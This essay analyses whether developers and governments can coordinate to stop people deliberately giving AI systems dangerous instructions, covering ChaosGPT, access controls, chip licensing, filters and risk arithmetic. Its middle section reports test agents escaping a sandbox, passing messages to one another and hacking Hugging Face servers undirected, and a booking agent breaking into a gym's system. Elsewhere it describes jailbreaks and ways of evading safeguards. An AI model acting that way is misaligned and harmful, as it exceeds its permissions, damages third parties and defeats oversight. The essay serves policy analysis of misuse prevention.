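# Whether coordination can prevent deliberately dangerous instructions being given to AI systems

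## Who can give an AI a dangerous instruction, and where it can be stopped

A dangerous instruction is a request, goal or standing order that a person knowingly gives an AI system in order to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the persecution of a government's critics. Developers and governments try to stop such instructions by limiting who may use a system, training it to refuse, and punishing people who misuse it. Much of this works only if many developers and governments do it at once, because a person whom one company turns away can go to another. Coordination means developers, governments or both keeping to common limits through agreement, law or shared practice. Experts disagree about whether coordination can succeed, and they often cite one small episode from 2023.

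On 5 April 2023 an anonymous user posted a YouTube video of ChaosGPT, a modified copy of Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT, free software released six days earlier, turns a language model into an agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal with little or no human oversight. The user types in a name, a character and some goals, and the software has the model break the goals into tasks, carry them out and pick the next ones. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official programming interface, and could browse the web, save files, execute code and talk to other agents. Its character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The Quint listed its five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.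 The user switched on "continuous mode" despite the software's warning that it might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

ChaosGPT responded mostly by searching the web. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* recounted that it googled "most destructive weapons", found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and turned to Twitter to attract followers interested in such weapons. It started a second agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to trick the agent into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to Google. The Decoder noted that its plan for manipulating the public included staying within the law. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

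ChaosGPT came to nothing because the model was not capable enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause mass harm, reports that it could not make workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. OpenAI's safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring, did little to stop it. The one refusal that Vice described came from the second agent, and it only deprived ChaosGPT of a helper. The survey also states that the project "bypassed" the model's safety filters, which suggests that this took skill, but in the press accounts the user just typed in the goals and the program started working on them.

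The episode became a standard example because giving the order took so little. The user had no known grievance or plan, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows that it may have been a joke. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives the fullest version of the worry in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argues that once people can set an AI's goals in plain language, almost anyone can give it a harmful one. People who want mass death have always existed, but they are rare and generally lack the means. If anyone could obtain a powerful AI, one or a few of these people would be enough to cause it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise holds that a single individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards, though it calls ChaosGPT itself "impotent".

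ChaosGPT supports only part of this. It makes it hard to believe that nobody will ever type the order, but it does not indicate how many people would mean it, or how many of those could make any progress toward the harm. A prankster's order is not a dangerous instruction in the sense above, since the prankster does not want the harm, but the model receives the same words either way.

### Who can instruct a model

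A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. The frontier models of 2023 are far behind those of 2026.

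The developer has the most influence, because it instructs the model through training. It chooses the text the model first learns from, then rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others, which is also how the model learns to refuse. A developer could train a model never to refuse, or to be loyal to a particular faction, and outsiders might not notice.

The next party that can give instructions is a business that builds a product on another company's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, calls this business a "downstream AI developer" in its glossary. It typically writes standing instructions that the model receives before anything a customer types, and decides which tools the model can use. The customer then writes a prompt. If the model refuses, the customer can try a jailbreak, an input that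 gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can fill all of these roles at once. They can write the standing instructions, type the prompts, and retrain the model on examples of obedience until it stops refusing. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do the same.

For ChaosGPT, OpenAI trained the model, Auto-GPT's developer supplied the loop, and the user supplied the goals. Every step went through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could in principle have spotted the requests and closed the account. If the same user had run an open-weight model on a home computer, no company would have had that chance.

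### Four places to intervene

A dangerous instruction can be stopped at four points: what developers build, who gets access to it, what the model agrees to do, and what happens to the person afterwards. This division is adapted from the Misuse Chain in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), in which a person acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond.

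Developers can limit a model's capabilities from the start by filtering its training data. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2 so that the model would be worse at producing them. Governments can act even earlier by restricting access to hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly because of concerns about surveillance within China. These measures do not depend on anyone recognising a dangerous request, but when a developer leaves out a capability, honest users lose it too.

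Controlling access means deciding who may use a model or its riskier abilities. The usual tool is the know-your-customer check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is, and who is behind them, before or while serving them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest comparing users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and parties under US trade restrictions. Companies that rent out computing power can make similar checks. Tiered access is a finer form of control that reserves stronger or riskier capabilities for users who have passed a check.

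Whether a model follows an instruction depends on its trained refusals and on filters that screen requests and answers. The filters of 2023 were crude. DALL-E 2, for example, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

After the model has produced the output, the developer can close the user's account and the police can pursue the user, provided somebody can connect the output to that person. Anderljung and Hazell describe two ways of making text traceable. The developer can make the model favour certain words in a pattern that a detector recognises, though a second model can remove the pattern by paraphrasing the text. Or the developer can keep a database of everything the model has written and search it for a match, which is expensive and bad for privacy. Punishment probably deters fraudsters more than it deters people who want to end the world.

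Anderljung and Hazell's chain also has a link between the misuse and the punishment, where defenders limit the damage, for instance by patching software before attackers reach it. This is part of resilience, society's ability to block, withstand and recover from attacks, whoever makes them and with whatever tools. Some people would rather rely on resilience, which does not require stopping the instruction.

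All these restrictions also block some legitimate use, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They support restricting capabilities only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted.

Identity checks, filters and account monitoring also rely on the developer still running the model. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that users can then remove safeguards more easily and use the model where nobody is monitoring. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For such models, the main remaining safeguards are developers' choices about what to build and release, and the law.

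### Three kinds of coordination

Developers can coordinate through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which has published shared guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities. One example in the guidance is to have novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with and without a model, and compare how often they succeed. The difference measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available means.

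In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more ambitious proposal. Developers would adopt "common limits" on how capable their models become, and would not exceed each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One measure of capability would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and set out three drawbacks of the measure. The exchange suggests that rival developers will discuss common limits in public. But Kaplan's stated worry is AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, and limits designed for that would affect dangerous instructions only indirectly.

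Developers can also coordinate with governments. In August 2026 the White House briefed the main AI companies on a framework under which they may give the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model's cyber capabilities before release. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that officials did not plan to publish the details. Officials call the scheme voluntary, but the center notes that the same government had several times tried to restrict access to frontier models on national security grounds, so companies may not feel free to decline.

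Finally, governments can coordinate with one another. The Bletchley Declaration, which followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit, recorded a shared concern about risks from frontier AI, including misuse. Such a declaration is much weaker than the regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention, where export controls restrict prohibited chemicals and their ingredients. Talks on autonomous weapons had largely stalled when Anderljung and Hazell wrote in 2023.

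The three kinds differ in whom they can bind. A pact among companies binds only the companies that join it and cannot be enforced with prison sentences. A government can compel the firms on its own territory. If a developer abroad prefers to stay out, generally only its own government can make it take part.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Even perfect control of instructions would not prevent all AI-caused harm, and an incident in July 2026 is the clearest case so far. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which the model has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that protect its public products in order to measure the most the models could do. The test environment gave the models no direct internet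 access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out anyway, through flaws they found in a software-distribution service inside the company's network. They used the service to reach the internet and left one another messages on it. Many were stuck on exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, and they worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of its servers. The research institute METR investigated independently. It counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 on the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

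No person had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's phrase for it is "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent's reasoning included the line "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF". It paused, and then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Stopping every bad instruction would not have prevented the attack, because nobody gave one. The instructions came from OpenAI's own staff, who had a legitimate purpose and would have passed any identity check. Some of the tools for stopping bad instructions might still have helped. For example, a filter can block high-risk hacking whether the idea came from a person or from the agent, but OpenAI had chosen to run the exercise without one.

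The two kinds of harm differ in the intention of the person giving the instruction. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional and exclude accidents and incompetence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunction. Most cases are easy to classify. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent hacked into the gym's system and interfered with the waiting list. This was not misuse, because nobody had wanted a break-in. Releasing a powerful agent with no limits and no particular target is harder to classify. It counts as a dangerous instruction if the person wants the harm, but as recklessness if they don't care whether it happens.

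The July attack is still relevant to deliberate harm because its agents showed at least two abilities that ChaosGPT lacked in 2023, hacking and keeping up a plan for days. Michael Dalton of OpenAI warned in August that attackers would soon use groups of agents like these on purpose, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### A question that evidence can answer

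The question of whether coordination can prevent dangerous instructions is too vague to test, because both "yes" and "no" are true in some sense. It becomes testable only when it specifies which instructions must be prevented, who would give them, how long prevention must last, and what failure rate is allowed.

Dangerous instructions range from writing a fraudulent email to designing a pathogen, and a success rate in preventing them that would be excellent for fraud could be useless for pathogens. The people who might give them range from a bored teenager to an intelligence service, and include the developer's own staff. Restrictions on the best closed models only delay access to dangerous capabilities if open-weight models catch up. In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited an official British estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities.

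A failure rate means little without the number of attempts. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. If each try were independent, the success rate would be about 7% per try, and an attacker with fifty tries would get through about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers close the accounts of people who keep trying, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Blocking 93% of attempts would be valuable for phishing emails, but the risk from a pathogen that could start a pandemic depends on how many serious attempts get through in a year across all the models attackers can use.

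## The case that access and use can be controlled

People who think coordination can work usually start from the small number of organisations that would have to take part. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a dangerous new capability normally appears first in a model that one of them controls. Few firms can make the chips that run these models, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and most AI computing power sits in large data centres. Many customers rent it from cloud providers, of which Anderljung and Hazell named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the largest. A government that wants to know who is running the most capable AI therefore has only a few firms to ask.

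The argument also depends on governments sharing at least one goal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they do, since every state has an interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material for the same reason, and the two countries can agree on this without trusting each other. The premise is plausible for terrorism but weak for some other harms. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups and state propaganda institutions, and some were building systems to monitor dissidents. A government that pays for such work will not help stop it. The case that control can work is therefore strongest for individuals and small groups who want to cause mass casualties.

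### Keeping the file and lending the tool

The reasoning behind access controls is older than today's models. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observed that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer might publish only part of the file, hoping to permit the good uses and prevent the bad ones, but no part of the file permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

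Shevlane's alternative, structured access, is for the developer to keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model through them. The developer sets use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. When OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, for example, it allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. The developer also has to keep users from altering the model or building a copy without the restrictions. A cap on queries, for instance, hinders distillation, which is training one model on a stronger model's outputs. If a capability turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it.

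These controls give developers considerable power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies can set the access rules, and that publishing a model does not distribute the power, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it. The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the bodies that set the rules.

That a developer can restrict a capability does not mean it should. Societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by punishing it afterwards, as Anderljung and Hazell concede. There is a good reason for this, since the police can find out what a suspect actually did, while a toolmaker has to guess what a customer will do. They reserve restrictions for exceptions such as nuclear weapons, which are very hard to defend against. To weigh a particular restriction, they in effect multiply four ratios:

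(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

One way to score a restriction is to divide the harm it prevents by the value it destroys, so that a score above 1 counts in its favour. Some invented numbers illustrate why people who hold this view care more about pathogens than about fraud. Suppose one virology question in a million is malicious, but the average harm is ten million times the value of an honest answer. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious questions and 1% of the honest ones then scores 900, if blocking a question removes the same share of the harm as of the value. For fraudulent emails, suppose one request in a thousand is malicious and the average harm is only ten times the value of an honest answer. Fraudulent emails look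 a lot like marketing, so a filter might block half of the malicious requests and a tenth of the honest ones. That filter scores 0.05, so the developer would do better to leave it off.

Anderljung and Hazell give toxin design as an example of a harm that does justify restriction. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to favor them instead. Within a few hours it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell would keep such programs behind an interface that blocks highly toxic results and logs who asked for what. They accept that some people could train their own version, but argue that it is still better if fewer people can do it. However, the example is a difficult case for the argument from few suppliers, because the researchers built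 MegaSyn from public data and software and ran it on a 2015 MacBook.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a three-part plan for nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. The most novel part is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, unlike ideas or data. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests, and infer that a group without chips cannot do much.

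Under their plan, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would record between visits. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several landmarks. That is enough to identify the country, so the chip could switch itself off if it were in the wrong one. The three expect these measures to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, not to work perfectly. A different worry, which Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, is that the link between computing power and capability drifts as algorithms become more efficient. If it does, a register of chips will gradually become a worse guide to who can do harm.

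Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI companies to protect model weights by giving fewer employees access to them, vetting staff more thoroughly and receiving warnings from intelligence agencies. These measures are meant to stop well-funded terrorists from stealing a model and employees from leaking one on principle. They are not meant to keep out superpowers. The three think that could take years, and American companies would lose many of their researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these firms. They also consider theft by a rival state less dangerous than publication, which permanently puts a model within reach of every terrorist. They therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

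For models that the public can use, developers combine refusals and filters with "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity resembles its activity on weapons topics. Identity checks let developers make exceptions, so that a verified virologist could ask about pathogens but a new anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards before release, because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified and a company cannot test for it alone. The law would presume developers partly responsible if somebody used their model to cause mass harm, which would push them to keep improving their safeguards without an agency prescribing how.

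### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft has worked on identity checks longer than on any other part of this programme. Its president, Smith (2023), told a Senate committee that the law should require AI developers "to know their customer, their cloud, and their content". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), a white paper of 8 December, extends the idea to several points in the supply chain. Anyone who provides frontier-scale computing power, or special access to a high-risk capability, would have to find out who is getting it and who ultimately controls it, and watch for signs of misuse or hijacking. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, the checks are modelled on anti-money-laundering law and would cover intermediaries and continue after the customer gets access. Otherwise, an attacker could use a respectable front company to pass the initial check.

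Checks in one country are of limited use if another country has none. Microsoft therefore proposes a common international baseline for when to look more closely at a customer, with minimum standards for verifying owners, keeping records and passing on information. This would take fairly modest coordination, because governments would need to agree only on what a provider must ask customers before giving them access, not on how capable AI should become.

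Smith wants Congress to legislate in the first half of 2027. He believes the AI sector cannot save itself, according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026). The prospects for legislation are poor, since the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bill, according to reports relayed by KBY Technologies. Microsoft also has an interest in the outcome, because large cloud companies can afford compliance departments and small ones often cannot.

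The proposal is weakest on open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Microsoft would leave them out of government testing, while KBY Technologies describes a narrower exemption for those below the frontier. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Smith says checks by cloud providers would add a layer of protection for open-weight models. They would, but only against people who run the models on rented computers.

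### One attacker, six controls

Suppose Microsoft's proposed checks are in force, and a man with some savings and no laboratory training wants an AI's help to produce and release a dangerous pathogen. He begins with an open-weight model because no developer will be watching the conversation. The best of these models need more hardware than he owns, so he tries to rent some. The cloud provider sees his name, his payment details and how much computing power he wants, but generally not what he types into the model. It may not check him closely, because Microsoft's proposal concerns frontier-scale computing power, and running a finished model takes far less than training one. If he settles for a smaller model that runs on his own computer, no cloud provider is involved.

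If the small model is not good enough and the provider turns him away, he can open an account with a company that runs a closed model. The company sees an email address and a payment card, but rarely a passport. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, under a policy Anthropic announced for July 2026, only a small subset of users, whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, may have to supply government identification and a selfie. Stricter checks would still establish his identity but not his intentions, and a first-time attacker has a clean record. Some people also hide who they are. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes servers that conceal users' identities from AI companies, and *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) covers an underground market in stolen AI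 credentials.

When a user asks a potentially dangerous question, the model can consider the whole conversation and may well refuse, but it can't verify anything the user says about themselves, such as a claim to be a vaccine researcher. To use Anderljung and Hazell's example, a criminal and a security engineer can both ask how best to break into a network, and the right answer depends on facts outside the conversation.

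A cover story that gets past the model may not get past the filter, which is a separate program. But filters have trouble with anything indirect. Anderljung and Hazell describe an image filter that lets through "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid" but might block any mention of "breast stroke". Our attacker gets some of his answers by asking indirectly, and the filter blocks others.

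Blocked requests are recorded, so a reviewer who looks at an account over several weeks can see that the same person keeps returning to the same forbidden subject. A filter that judges one message at a time cannot detect this pattern. Reviewers miss work that someone spreads across several accounts or companies, and they tend to look at accounts a filter has already flagged. By the time they act, the person may already have what he wanted.

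If the reviewers catch an attacker, the company can close the account and report him. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. The police can then look at things no AI company knows about, such as what he has been buying. But they need a real name, and they cannot follow up a case that nobody noticed. Anthropic's case studies cover only the operations it found, so they show that review catches some serious attackers, but not what share of them.

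### Why imperfect prevention might be enough

A patient expert could probably get past all six controls. People who favour control reply that such attackers are very rare, and that experts have the least need of an AI. Someone who needs a model to explain basic laboratory work is unlikely to be brilliant at evading filters, acquiring false identities and covering their tracks. But a person can be good at computers and bad at biology, and the argument depends heavily on how many such people exist.

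Spam filters are an encouraging precedent. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it, according to Anderljung and Hazell. Filters don't stop all spam, but each message does little harm, so blocking most of them prevents most of the harm, whereas a single pathogen could cause a pandemic.

A better argument is that failed attempts can expose the attacker. The attacker in the earlier calculation, with a 7% chance per try, almost certainly succeeds within fifty tries only if nothing happens to him when he fails. If each failure instead carries a 20% chance that somebody identifies him and stops the whole effort, his chance of ever succeeding drops to about 27%, however many times he is willing to try. With a 50% chance of exposure, it drops to about 13%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang value identity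 checks partly for this reason, because a banned user who has to prove who he is cannot simply open another account. Where accounts are anonymous, he can open a new one within minutes, and the odds return to what they were.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse Anthropic described involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This fits the view that access and use can be controlled, since better safeguards may be the reason. But those models may have been available for less of the period, or the people misusing them may have been harder to catch.

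### Whether the layers fail independently

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares its layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attacker gets through only where the holes line up. The amount of protection depends on whether the layers fail independently, and there are good reasons to think they often do not.

Suppose each of six controls stops half of all attackers. If the controls fail independently, one attacker in 64, or 1.6%, gets past all six. Suppose instead that a tenth of the attackers are skilled and pass each control nine times in ten, while the others pass each one 46% of the time. Each control still stops about half of all attackers, but about 6% now get past all six, nearly four times as many. Almost nine in ten of those who get through are skilled. Adding more controls of the same kind would mostly stop more of the unskilled attackers.

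Some tricks also defeat several layers at once. A stolen account gets an attacker past the identity check, gives the reviewer a misleading history and leads the police to the wrong person. Publishing the weights does more damage, removing all six controls above except the check on rented computing power, which an attacker can avoid by buying a computer. Toh and Jain therefore propose tiered access with regulators in charge. Anyone could download simple models anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, through a monitored service.

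Layers can also strengthen each other. A refusal that would achieve little by itself can prompt a review, and a report from one company can alert another before the attacker arrives. This works only if companies keep records and share them, which is a large part of what Microsoft wants governments to require.

Controls outside AI are the least likely to fail along with the others. Someone with good instructions for making a weapon still needs materials, and a company that synthesises DNA or chemicals can screen the order whichever model the customer used. Anderljung and Hazell think that for toxins such measures probably matter even more than restrictions on AI. A stolen AI account won't get an attacker past a supplier's checks, although a capable enough model might help him look like a legitimate customer.

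## The case that someone will always get through

Layered controls can make any one attacker unlikely to succeed, but some people argue that the number of potential attackers is the bigger problem. If a billion people can use a powerful AI system, even a tiny share with murderous intentions is several people, and even one success may be unacceptable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, illustrates this worry with past weapons. A person with a rock might have harmed 5 people, a person with a bomb 100, and a person with a nuclear weapon in 1945 about 250,000. By extension, one person misusing an AI more powerful than any earlier tool could harm everyone.

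The nuclear example is misleading because no individual could have built or delivered the bomb of 1945, which took a government and a huge industrial programme. Weapons have become far more destructive, but states have mostly kept the worst ones to themselves. The argument therefore depends on AI making mass destruction easy, not just possible.

### The arithmetic

Suppose n people have access to a system, and each has the same probability p of giving it a catastrophic instruction in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person gives the instruction is

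1 − (1 − p)^n

If a billion users each have an independent one in 100 million chance of giving the instruction, the chance that at least one does is about 99.995%. With 10,000 users, it is about 0.01%. When each user's chance is small, the result depends almost entirely on the number of users multiplied by that chance, which is the expected number of people who give the instruction. That is 10 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

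For a dangerous instruction to lead to a catastrophe, the person giving it has to get past the safeguards and then carry out the plan. If s is the share who get past the safeguards, and c is the share of those who can carry out the plan, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p × s × c)^n. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks down the risk from ransomware in a similar way, with separate factors for the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

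The table keeps p at one in 100 million and varies the rest. All the figures are invented.

| People with access | Share who pass the safeguards | Share who can carry out the plan | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | all | all | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 | all | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 39% |
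| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.000005 | 0.0005% |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold cut in any of them reduces the expected number of successes tenfold, so the factor that can change the most matters most. Access can change enormously, since a public product may have 100,000 times as many users as a vetted programme. A safeguard that stops 90% of attackers gives a tenfold cut, and one that stops 99% gives a hundredfold cut. The share who can carry out the plan is the most worrying factor because better AI raises it. In the table, raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 more than cancels the benefit of the safeguards. It is also hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons.

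The value of a safeguard also depends on the other factors. If ten successes a year are expected without it, a safeguard that stops half of them lowers the chance of at least one only from 99.995% to 99.3%. If 0.01 are expected, the same safeguard halves the chance, from 1% to 0.5%. Refusals and filters are therefore most effective against catastrophes that few people want and even fewer can cause.

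Someone is more likely to get through over a longer period. If the risk is 1% a year and stays the same, the chance of it happening at least once is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century.

### When people do not act independently

The formula treats users as separate draws from one large pool, but the 10,000 people in a vetted programme are not a random sample. Vetting should lower the share with bad intentions, but a programme for biologists will have an unusually high share who could make a pathogen. Averages hide such differences. Experts at a workshop described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* noted that the top eight brokers who sell access to hacked networks account for 80% of the listings. A model that helps only weak criminals would therefore raise the average skill of criminals more than it raises the damage they do.

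Attackers also share what they learn. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak. If they keep their findings to themselves, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through, and the average number who do is one. If anyone who finds a jailbreak posts it online, the chance of at least one success is still 65%, but any success lets all ten through, so the average rises to 6.5.

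A shared weakness can also make it less likely that anyone succeeds. Suppose all ten attackers depend on the same flaw, which has a 10% chance of existing. Then there is a 90% chance that nobody gets through and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average number of successes is still one, as it was when they worked separately, but the chance of at least one success has fallen from 65% to 10%. This would help against pathogen attacks, where the first success may be the catastrophe, but much less against attacks that do most damage when many happen at once.

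In practice, the biggest problem is that nobody knows p. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in 100 million or one in 100 billion. With a billion users, no safeguards and no practical obstacles, the chance of at least one success is 99.995% in the first case and 1% in the second, so the overall chance is about 50%. Putting the average value of p into the formula gives 99.3%, which is far too high. A very small p doesn't by itself make the risk small when n is very large, but it doesn't follow that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

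### When the most mistaken person decides

The formula describes people who want to do harm, but similar arithmetic applies to people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one member of a group can act on behalf of everybody.

For example, suppose five developers have trained similar models and are deciding whether to publish the weights. All of them want what is best for the world. Publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1, but they can only estimate that value. Their estimates are −1.8, −1.3, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.2. The average, −0.84, is close to the truth, and four developers keep their weights private. The fifth, whose estimate is furthest from the truth, publishes. Everyone can use that one public copy, so the fifth developer's choice decides the outcome for all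 five.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Developers in a larger group are no more reckless, but there are more chances for one of them to be too optimistic.

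One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most reviled pest. Another example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

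The curse matters for deliberate harm because a well-meaning publisher can give a malicious user the means to cause it. Once one developer has released a dangerous model, attackers can use it without passing anyone's account checks, however careful the other developers are.

Well-meaning actors can reduce the problem by pooling their evidence, taking a vote, or requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before acting alone. In one version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Actors can also defer to national laws, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this only moves the curse from actors to countries, since the country with the most favourable view of the action will probably allow it. Sharing evidence also helps because developers who rely on the same safety tests will tend to be right or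 wrong together, so five of them will behave more like one.

Unilateral action has defenders. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in response, observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would probably have voted against it. They accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because earlier societies were too deferential. That seems a weaker defence of publishing a dangerous model, because nobody can take the weights back if the maverick is wrong.

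The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everybody's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block it. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this power through their vetoes. An AI treaty faces both problems, because a country whose signature is essential can block it and a capable country that stays outside can undo it.

### A world of easy weapons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument about malicious people furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines instead that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

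In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. In Bostrom's imagined history, Szilard could have persuaded them only by explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret. If the government closed university physics departments, the displaced students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. If it confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. Bostrom's optimistic version of this history includes ruined cities, frequent police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

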